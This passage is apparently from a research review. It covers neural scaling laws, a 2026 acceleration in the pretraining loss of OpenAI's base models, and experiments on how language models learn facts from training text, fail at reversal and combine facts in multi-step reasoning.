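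They then plotted a separate learning curve for each context length n. Predictions from a few tokens stop improving early, while predictions from a long context need much more text before they improve at all. According to the theory, the curves should coincide after dividing the corpus size by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ. The curves nearly coincided on both corpora, and the match usually got visibly worse with values of β or γ outside the measured range. The exception was the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7, clearly below the measured 0.88.

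The overall loss also fell at about the predicted rate. For TinyStories, the exponent agreed with the prediction within the margin of error when estimated from up to 10 of the first 12 points on the learning curve. For WikiText, it agreed when estimated from all 8 points. The theory had no constants to adjust afterward, so this agreement is much stronger evidence than a curve fitted to the losses themselves.

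A separate measurement supports the assumption about nearby tokens, since it indicates that the models learned to use short contexts quickly. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, once the corpus was large enough to show the correlations, the remaining error fell faster than the overall loss.

All of this evidence comes from small models with usable contexts of a few tens of tokens. If the TinyStories exponent held indefinitely, a thousand times as much text would make the usable context about 50 times as long, or one to two thousand tokens. But the correlations in WikiText follow a different power law at distances beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used only the shorter distances. Commercial developers train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, where the relevant correlations may weaken at yet another rate.

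Multiplying by n^γ rescales the whole loss, including the floor, so the curves can coincide only while the floor is a small part of the loss. The exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 may therefore describe the range in the experiments better than the approach to the floor.

### Other explanations of scaling laws

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) start from skills instead of distances. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skills, that a model learns the most frequently useful ones first, and that their frequencies follow a power law. Suppose the skill of rank k is useful in proportion to 1/k^1.5. The total usefulness of the skills a model has not yet learned then falls as one over the square root of the number it has learned, so halving the excess loss takes four times as many skills. If every skill takes the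 same number of examples to learn, a skill four times further down the list needs 4^1.5 = 8 times as much text. Eight times as much text therefore halves the excess loss, which makes the exponent for text 1/3. A different distribution of skills would give a different exponent.

Łukasz Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' law and Hilberg's hypothesis*, starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. The hundredth most common word, for example, occurs about a tenth as often as the tenth. A text with such frequencies keeps introducing new words as it gets longer, but at a declining rate, which is Heaps' law. Dębowski links this vocabulary growth to Hilberg's hypothesis, that uncertainty falls as a power law as context gets longer, and then to the scaling law.

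Cagnetta and colleagues also use a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, in the step that involves γ. This makes the two theories partly compatible, since Dębowski suggests a source for the decline in uncertainty and Cagnetta's group measures its speed. However, Cagnetta's group objects that Dębowski's example is highly stylised and may not capture how distant words in real text depend on each other.

Barkeshli and colleagues found that the loss can follow a power law even without the power law in the data that both explanations rely on. They built a network of 8,192 points with 53,292 random links between them and generated sequences by repeatedly moving from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour. Each point had about 13 neighbours, so none was much more common than the others, and correlations between steps shrank exponentially with distance, much faster than a power law. Yet when two-layer transformers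 learned to predict the next step, their excess loss followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.75 for the amount of data and 1.03 for the number of parameters.

This is less surprising given that the next point depends only on the current one, so a program can solve the task with a table of pair counts. The random error in each probability falls as 1/√D, and the excess loss from a small error is proportional to the error squared, so the excess loss falls as 1/D. This power law, with an exponent of 1, comes from the statistics of sampling rather than from the data.

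Barkeshli and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on web text and on progressively simpler imitations of it. The simplest imitation chose each word using only the previous one, as in one of Shannon's samples. The exponent for text stayed near 0.5 throughout. Longer context doesn't help with the simplest imitation, so the growth of usable context can't explain the exponent there, and at least one other mechanism produces similar behaviour.

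That value is also well above 0.185 and 0.141. Part of the gap probably comes from the method, because Barkeshli's group estimated a floor and held the number of parameters fixed, but the comparison shows how uncertain the "true" exponent still is. A power law alone is weak evidence for any of these theories. Cagnetta's group has better evidence because it predicted specific exponents and how the curves for different context lengths relate to each other.

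### What more parameters add

Some regularities are clear in the corpus but don't fit in the model. Word2vec with 200 dimensions, for example, can't store a 201st pattern, however much text it trains on. A transformer can store patterns in more complicated ways, but it also has a limited number of parameters.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) measured the limit in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws*, using biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birthplace, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. Specifying one of 300 universities, for example, takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. A model that gives the person's university a probability of 1/300 has stored none of this information, while a model that is certain of the right answer has stored all 8.2 bits.

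Summed over all the people, these gains came to a maximum of about 2 bits per parameter. The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach that maximum, and with 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers, with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of tokens. These sequences contain no regularities, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the researchers added sequences, the amount of stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is higher than the 2 bits for the biographies, but the tasks differ. In the biographies,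 a model has to connect details to a name across differently worded sentences, while a random sequence always appears in the same form.

When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity. As the corpus grew beyond that point, they memorised particular passages less and generalised better.

Large models also have to generalise, as a rough calculation shows. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters hold about 25 billion bits. A trillion tokens at a loss of 3 bits each contain 3 trillion bits, so the model could memorise less than 1 per cent of the corpus. Storing a regularity that improves predictions in millions of passages is a much better use of this space than storing any one passage. More parameters leave room for regularities that help less often, and eventually for facts that few passages mention.

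This account fits the separate terms for text and parameters in Hoffmann's formula, but it doesn't predict the exponent for parameters. The derivation from correlations doesn't either, because it assumes the model is large enough.

### The faster fall in loss in 2026

Developers rarely publish the losses of their commercial models, but OpenAI did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of the company's base models on its own code, which it kept out of their training data. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean).

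| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

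Some losses from different years may not be comparable because OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, after GPT-4, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If a model's total surprise on a file is 225, its loss per token is 0.90 when the tokenizer splits the file into 250 tokens, but 1.00 when it splits the file into 225. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. But the change came in 2024, so it can't explain why the loss started falling faster in 2026. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, using OpenAI's code and the same tokenizer, so that figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's recent ones.

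Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. OpenAI notes that writing out a chain of reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities but doesn't reduce its loss. Jared Kaplan, whose group found the scaling laws of 2020, responded to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing Anthropic's own falling curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models: GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost equal losses of 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. The difference in scores came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers.

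The faster fall might seem to contradict a theory in which the text alone sets the exponent. If the exponent and the floor stay the same, the yearly fall in loss is proportional to the excess loss and to the logarithm of the text's yearly growth factor. If text was the only limit and its amount doubled every year until 2026, a fall 7.1 times as fast would require the text to grow at least 2^7.1 ≈ 137-fold a year, and no developer can keep finding new text at that rate.

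But OpenAI plotted loss against dates, while the theory relates it to the amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for a version with training computation on the horizontal axis. Developers can also change the mix of training text, and including more code could quickly lower the loss on code even if the total amount of text stayed the same.

Better training methods can also help a model learn more from each token. In the formula above, this reduces the constant B and moves the whole curve down without changing the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect constants to differ between kinds of networks even when exponents are the same. Several such improvements within a few months would look like a steeper trend in a plot against time.

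OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only in small part to AI doing the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The published losses fit this explanation, because according to thezvi they barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the explanation is right, the fast decline in loss should slow down once OpenAI has caught up.

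Some improvements might change the exponent itself. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help more as training grows. In its invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times the computation, which is equivalent to raising the exponent by about 11 per cent. If the same held for text, the TinyStories exponent would rise from 0.185 to about 0.206, a much smaller change than the sevenfold acceleration. But the theory allows for larger changes. In simple artificial languages, convolutional networks improved faster with more data than transformers did, and Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that an undiscovered kind of network might also improve faster than transformers on real language.

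OpenAI's results can't settle whether the exponent has changed, because nobody knows the floor for its code. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 could represent a small or a very large part of the excess loss. The following table uses the TinyStories exponent for illustration, though code would have its own:

| Assumed floor | Fall in excess loss | Increase in text that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|
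| 0 | 16% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | 12 times |
| 0.7 | 71% | 870 times |

To test the theory properly, researchers would train old and new kinds of models, each with enough parameters, on increasingly large samples of the same corpus and measure their loss on the same held-out text. If the new models had a lower loss but the same exponent, the acceleration would be consistent with the theory. If their loss also fell more steeply as the samples grew, the statistics of the text would not be enough to determine the exponent.

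## What in the text a model learns a fact from, 2022 to 2026

A scaling law describes a model's average loss over a whole corpus, but not which passages the model learned a particular fact from. For the fact that Dante was born in Florence, the obvious candidates are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted such documents in the training data of several models. BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of trivia questions correctly when about 10 training documents mentioned both the question's subject and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did.

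People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions are not simply harder. Documents that mention only one of a fact's two entities also seemed to matter less than documents that mention both. When the two entities were mentioned together fewer than five times, the number of documents about either one alone no longer correlated with the model's accuracy.

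This is still a correlation, and entities with many joint mentions usually have a lot of other text about them. Kandpal and colleagues therefore took a sample of questions, removed the documents containing the relevant joint mentions, and retrained a smaller model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially on questions that had lost many documents. But they had removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, including everything else those documents contained about either entity, so the loss of joint mentions may not have been the only cause.

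### Removing joint mentions during training

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) ran a more precise test in *Rewriting History*, using the OLMo 2 family of models. The developers of OLMo 2 publish the training data, its order and copies of the models saved throughout training, so researchers can return to a saved copy, change the text that comes next and repeat the training from there.

The facts covered 12 relations, such as capital cities, citizenship and the makers of products. For each stretch of training, the researchers chose facts that the model had always got wrong before the stretch, got right at its end and still got right much later. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of one of these facts. In a broader version, they replaced every document that mentioned either one. They repeated each training run five times because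 even identical runs gave slightly different results.

| Model size | Steps repeated | Share of all steps so far | Documents replaced, both entities | Documents replaced, either entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,500–2,000 | 25% | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1 billion | 2,500–3,000 | 17% | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7 billion | 2,000–2,150 | 7% | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7 billion | 3,000–3,150 | 5% | 0.5% | 17.3% |

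Without the joint mentions, accuracy fell in all four cases but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the baseline of always choosing the most common answer for a relation, such as the same country for everyone's citizenship. If the model had learned these facts only from joint mentions in that stretch, its accuracy should have dropped to the baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on all other facts barely changed, so the replacement had not simply damaged the model.

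Nadkarni and colleagues caution that the model had already trained on joint mentions in earlier text. As the table shows, they changed at most the last quarter of the training so far, so a model may have been close to the right answer before the stretch began. They also suggest that the model might connect the two entities through a chain of documents, or learn from joint mentions of other terms that it represents similarly. Searching for exact names can miss documents that express a fact in other words, and it also finds many that don't express the fact. When GPT-5 judged a sample, most documents with both names were on the right topic, but only a fraction contained enough information to answer the question.

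Documents that mention only one of the entities must contribute something, because the model learned nothing in the harsher version, even though the earlier joint mentions were still there. These documents might contain evidence about the fact, as when Athens appears with ministries and embassies. Or they might only keep a name familiar enough for the model to use what it learned earlier.

Joint mentions cause some of the learning. When the researchers moved documents with joint mentions from the next stretch of training data into an earlier one, the model got more of the facts right early, though never all of them.

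They also tested exam questions, many of which can't be reduced to a pair of names. For each question, they used a search method to rank documents by the words shared with the question and its answer, then replaced the top 1,000. On science questions that the 1-billion-parameter model had just learned, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 48.3 per cent, against a baseline of 25 per cent. On a broader set of exam subjects, it fell only from 89.8 to 76.0 per cent.

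### Facts that survive in Persian text

Researchers can rule out the influence of earlier text in a language by starting with a model that has never trained on that language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They tested it on 500 facts, each with one right answer and four plausible wrong ones. For a capital, the wrong answers included the country's largest city other than the capital.

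A correct answer in Persian could still come from the English training. To separate this from what a model learned from the Persian text, the researchers scored each model in Persian on the facts it got wrong in English, where it had little to transfer. The last column of the table shows this score.

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts wrong in English |
|---|---|---|
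| none | 26.0% | 24.1% |
| complete | 46.6% | 32.1% |
| without sentences naming both subject and object | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| without any sentence naming the subject | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 30.1% |

Removing the joint mentions hardly changed the score in the last column, but removing every sentence about the subject lowered it to that of the model that had never trained on Persian. The remaining evidence must therefore have been mostly in sentences that name the subject without the object. The last row shows that the loss of text alone did not cause the drop.

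This evidence may not be very indirect, because Oji and colleagues removed only single sentences, and they suspect that the models learned from documents that name the subject in one sentence and the object in another. The difference between 30.1 and 24.4 per cent amounts to only about 12 facts, because the models got only about 240 facts wrong in English. The gap grows to 12 percentage points when the wrong answers are chosen randomly, but that test is easier, since a general association between Persian names and Iranian cities is often enough to pass it.

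In another version, the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that kept the name. Accuracy was 28.0 per cent, lower than when they removed the sentences. This counts against the idea that passages about an entity help only by keeping its name familiar, although repeating similar sentences may itself have lowered accuracy.

Transfer from English to Persian was limited. With every Persian sentence about the subject removed, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9 per cent of the facts it got right in English, compared with 27.5 per cent for the model without Persian training. Facts about subjects mentioned fewer than 1,000 times in the English corpus hardly transferred at all.

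### Indirect evidence for grammar

In these experiments, researchers have to decide in advance which passages might matter. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, avoid this by estimating how a model's behaviour would change if any one training sentence were missing. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used them to study how small transformers learn English grammar. The basic estimate for sentence i is

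change in behaviour ≈ (1/N) × qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The gradient q describes how small changes in the parameters affect the behaviour, and gᵢ describes how they affect the loss on sentence i. The matrix H describes how the average loss curves around the trained parameters, which determines how far the parameters would move without the sentence. A sentence has a large helpful influence if reducing the loss on it also improves the behaviour. For large networks, H has to be approximated, and the researchers also rescaled the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.

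The behaviour was a preference for the grammatical sentence in a pair, such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" over the same sentence with *herself*. The study covered 15 grammatical phenomena and 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. Hand-written rules identified direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself. Direct evidence made up at most 34.1 per cent of the 60,000 most influential sentences for any phenomenon, and the median was 5.7 per cent. One influential sentence for the example above was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a plural subject and a matching pronoun but no clause like "who left Victoria" between them.

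To check these estimates, Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences for each phenomenon and retrained the models. Accuracy fell further than when they removed random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points. Accuracy fell further for all 15 phenomena and all five of the models they started from. The sentences were also specific to their phenomenon, since removing the sentences chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

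Direct evidence made up a small share partly because the corpus contained little of it. For ten of the phenomena, there were fewer than 60,000 direct sentences, too few to fill the list of influential sentences. Direct evidence was still more common on that list than in the corpus as a whole. Some of the rules for what counted as direct were also narrow. For agreement in phrases like "this sketch", a sentence counted as direct only if its noun was on the test's word list, so "compete with those products" counted as indirect even though it is the same construction with different words. The largest losses were mostly in grammar that the models had barely learned to begin with.

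Even with these reservations, the study gives good evidence that models learn grammar from sentences that only partly resemble the construction. Grammatical rules apply to many words, so a sentence about television personalities can help a model with one about adults who left Victoria. Facts about particular entities are harder to learn this way, since a list of all the other capitals in the world doesn't reveal the capital of Greece.

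### Identifying a city from scattered distances

A model can also infer a fact about one entity from evidence spread over many documents, even if none of them states it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) showed this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which means training the finished model further, on a small new corpus of distances and directions between real cities and places with invented labels, such as "City 50337". In one case City 50337 was Paris, but no statement about it mentioned Paris or any other city within 2,000 kilometres.

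The model trained on about 5,000 statements of distance for each of five disguised cities. One statement gave City 50337's distance from Sydney as about 16,900 kilometres, which fits every point on a large circle around Sydney. The distance to a second city usually narrows the location to two points, and the distance to a third leaves one. The researchers added random errors to the distances, so the model had to combine many statements to locate a city accurately.

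Ten models trained in this way correctly named the city a label stood for 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. They also gave a 57 per cent probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Both scores were well above those for the same answers with the labels swapped, so the models were not just guessing famous cities.

GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the location during training, rather than recalling individual distances and combining them when asked.

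Direct association can't explain this result, because "City 50337" and "Paris" never occur together in the new corpus. The useful information is in combinations of a label, a known city and a number. How often "City 50337" occurs with "Sydney" is very weak evidence of where the place is. The models also relied on their earlier training, in which they had learned the locations of the known cities and facts about Paris.

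In other tasks, models that trained only on inputs and outputs of simple functions could often write down the function, such as x + 14. Others trained on individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 per cent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Yet for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities they gave were enough to identify the coin they had trained on.

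Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable. Their models struggled with more complicated functions, and did only somewhat better than the baseline when a hidden pair of functions had no label. The researchers also designed the corpora to make the inference possible, while an ordinary corpus contains much irrelevant text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a later experiment in which models could describe the behaviour they had been trained to display, and classes this as the same kind of inference.

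A developer who deletes every document that states a dangerous fact may still leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

### Facts learned in one direction

Models can also fail to make a much simpler inference from a fact that is explicit in the text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order.

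| Order during training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

For facts stated with the name first, the researchers also checked the probabilities and found that, given the description, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. A model that had learned only which name and description go together would have favoured the right name, because the PMI of two words is the same whichever comes first.

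The cause is that training on "A is B" teaches the model to predict B from A, but to predict A only from the text before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the same point, that training on the forward sentence does not directly reinforce the prediction needed to answer a reversed question. Models easily reverse a sentence that is in the prompt, because attention then has access to both names.

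The problem also seems to affect real facts. In one test, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, as with Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked about the parents it had named, it could name the famous child only 33 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect this is because few texts mention the parent first, but they couldn't check GPT-4's training data. The gap could also arise if its developers trained it not to reveal personal information, but the original Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same difference.

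Adding more text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that many facts remain rare even in trillions of tokens, because of Zipf's law. They trained models on every passage twice, once forwards and once in reverse order with names kept intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

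Showing a model that relations are reversible also doesn't help much. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this in an artificial world with 1,000 entities and 20 relations. The training text gave nearly all the facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. Models trained to predict the next token got almost none of those 200 right in reverse. Models trained to fill in hidden words, with text on both sides available, got all of them right, but their accuracy fell to zero if training never hid the entity that the reversed question asks for.

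Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the successful models probably store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. The models' activations for the two were far apart, and a probe found no consistent direction leading from one to the other, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

Next-token prediction does not make reversal impossible. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding suitable examples to the training text is enough for reversal, even in a transformer with one layer. In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, models could also work out a function's input from its output after training only on the opposite order. A model can invert a function like x + 14 using arithmetic it learned earlier, but it has no rule for deriving an invented composer's name from the title of a piece.

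### Association without the relation

Even in the right direction, a model may learn that two names go together without learning how they are related. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this by adding the word "not". They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and compared two probabilities:

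negation ratio = P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is") / P(Copperton | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that has learned the relation should give a ratio well above 1, but after training on ten direct wordings of each fact, the ratio was close to 1. The models gave Copperton a much higher probability than other cities, but they did so almost as strongly after "not".

The researchers then expressed the same facts as small puzzles. One passage might give London, Paris and Rome the colours red, green and blue, and add that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear with France in this passage, so the model can't tell from co-occurrence that Paris is the capital. The colours also change from one passage to the next, so the model can't learn a fixed colour for France. To predict the colour reliably, it has to learn which city is the capital and look up that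 city's colour.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

| Question | After direct statements | After puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| simple question | 100% | 100% |
| multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% |

Accuracy on questions that combine two facts also rose from 38.8 to 92.5 per cent. The simple questions could not reveal the difference, because the association alone is enough to answer them. (The scores for reversed questions are not comparable with those of Berglund and colleagues, since the models here saw five worked examples first and had only 20 cities to choose from.)

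The association and the relation also seem to depend on different parts of the network. After training on direct statements, undoing the changes in the middle layers removed the model's ability to answer simple questions, while multiple choice depended on the lowest third of the layers. Zhang and colleagues then reset the upper two thirds and trained on the same statements again, which raised the multiple-choice score from 58.2 to 71.3 per cent. The direct statements therefore contained more than the model had first learned from them. They suggest that the model learns the association faster and that this alone minimises the loss, so further training does not teach it the relation.

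Larger corpora can also contain misleading associations. Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi (2023), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that models tend to favour words that often occur with the subject. For example, a model may name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" occurs with "Canada" more often than "Ottawa" does.

The Andoria experiments covered only fine-tuning on a small number of facts in two styles of text. During its original training, a model encounters a well-known capital in news reports, travel guides, histories and addresses, and an association between two names alone doesn't predict all of these texts equally well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this variety may be why models learn common facts in a more usable form.

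## How far learned regularities support reasoning, 2022 to 2026

A model that has learned two facts in a usable form may still have to combine them to answer a question. A page about France is unlikely to describe the climate of its capital, but it probably names Paris, and a page about Paris probably describes the climate there. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) uses this example to explain how a model can connect facts that rarely appear together in its training text. Text is local, meaning that a document usually covers a few closely related topics, but a model can chain regularities from one topic to the next.

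### Chaining local regularities

Suppose that A occurs with B in some documents and B occurs with C in others, but A never occurs with C. The corpus then provides no direct estimate of P(C | A), the probability of C given A. If A affects C only through B, the estimate can still come from the other probabilities:

P(C | A) = P(B | A) × P(C | B) + P(not B | A) × P(C | not B)

If P(B | A) = 0.9, P(C | B) = 0.8 and P(C | not B) = 0.1, chaining gives P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If B is true 30 per cent of the time overall, someone who knew only how common C is would guess 0.31.

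The condition that A matters only through B is essential. All penguins are birds and most birds can fly, but it doesn't follow that penguins can probably fly, because being a penguin affects flight in ways that being a bird does not capture.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that chaining gives less biased estimates than answering directly in the simple case where the variables form a chain and training covers only neighbouring pairs. Their idealised model assigns equal probability to all answers for pairs it has never encountered. For familiar pairs, its probabilities lie between the true values and an even split. If each probability in the example is moved a tenth of the way towards 0.5, chaining gives 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.68, which is much closer to the true value of 0.73 than the direct answer of 0.5.

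They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Each training sample gave the values of variables from one neighbourhood, and no sample included both variables from any of 25 strongly related pairs. The models had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, either directly or after writing out values for further variables.

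Writing out intermediate variables made the estimates significantly more accurate, and it worked about as well when the model chose the variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Writing out irrelevant variables did not help. The benefit disappeared when each sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, so the model had no reliable steps to chain.

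A model that trained on local samples and wrote out its steps gave estimates very close to the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens of training. A model trained on nearly complete samples, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy when answering directly. One likely reason is that a model that chains direct links has much less to learn, because these worlds had only about 100 direct links, while their 100 variables form 4,950 pairs.

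### Two-step questions

Researchers call written intermediate steps a chain of thought. To test whether a model can also combine facts inside the network, before it writes anything, they often use a two-step prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to get from the song to Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and from him to his mother, without writing his name.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model can complete by identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. They tested whether mentioning the song strengthened the model's internal recall of Wonder, and whether stronger recall made the model use what it had learned about him. For some types of relation, they found both steps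 in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second, and larger models were better only at the first.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* summarizes how Anthropic researchers traced two reasoning steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model internally identified Texas, then predicted Austin.

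A correct answer doesn't prove that a model chained two facts, because the complete answer may have been in its training text. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans ruled this out by fine-tuning models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on invented facts. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models also trained on complete two-step examples about other people. The models then had to name the city where Russ's spouse was born.

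| Source of the two facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| fine-tuning, in separate documents | chance level |
| fine-tuning, in the same document | above chance |
| the prompt | above chance |
| one from fine-tuning, one from original training | about 20% |

The models did well when they wrote out the steps, even when the facts came from separate documents. The second row is weaker evidence of chaining, because models can associate *Russ* directly with *Showing* if both names appear in the same document. The last row is the best evidence that models can chain facts internally, because the people were invented, so the models could not have learned the combined answers. But the models answered about 65 per cent of the second-step questions when these were asked separately, so they combined facts they had learned only about a third of the time.

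Part of the difficulty is that a transformer passes through its layers only once for each token it writes. To combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step, it has to identify the bridge, the entity that links them, in one layer and look up the second fact in a later one. If it writes the bridge down, the name becomes part of the input and passes through all the layers again, so the same stored facts are available for the second step. Layer order isn't the whole explanation, because models still failed when Balesni and colleagues trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones.

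### Training far past memorisation

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that a transformer can learn to chain facts internally if training continues long after it has memorised its data. They trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 invented entities and on many two-step combinations of these facts. After about 14,000 steps, the model had memorised the training data but answered at most 9.2 per cent of new two-step questions correctly. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered almost all of them correctly.

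This delayed improvement is known as grokking, and Wang and colleagues explain it by how much a model has to store. Their training set contained about 38,000 facts that were used in combinations, and about 274,000 combinations, a ratio of 7.2 combinations per fact. Memorising everything means storing about 312,000 items, while a model that chains facts needs at most about 76,000. It stores up to two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for the first step and one in the upper layers for the second. Training gradually favours the more compact solution. Raising the ratio of combinations to facts made the improvement come sooner, but adding entities at the same ratio did not.

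The training data also included some facts that never appeared in a combination. The model never learned to chain these, even after 2 million steps, because nothing in training had led it to store a second copy in the upper layers. This limit did not apply to comparisons, such as which of two entities has the larger value, where neither lookup depends on the other's result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the problem to the second step. Their model could use a new fact for the first step, but for the second step it could use only facts that had filled that role during training. When the model trained on a single fact, its lower layers already found the answer and its upper layers learned only to output it. Running the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second pass could use the facts stored for the first pass.

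The limit also appears in ordinary sentences. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 per cent of simple questions but only about 1 per cent of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding two-step statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on questions about them to as much as 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 per cent. Statements that named the friend helped only if the training text also included some that, like the questions, left the name out.

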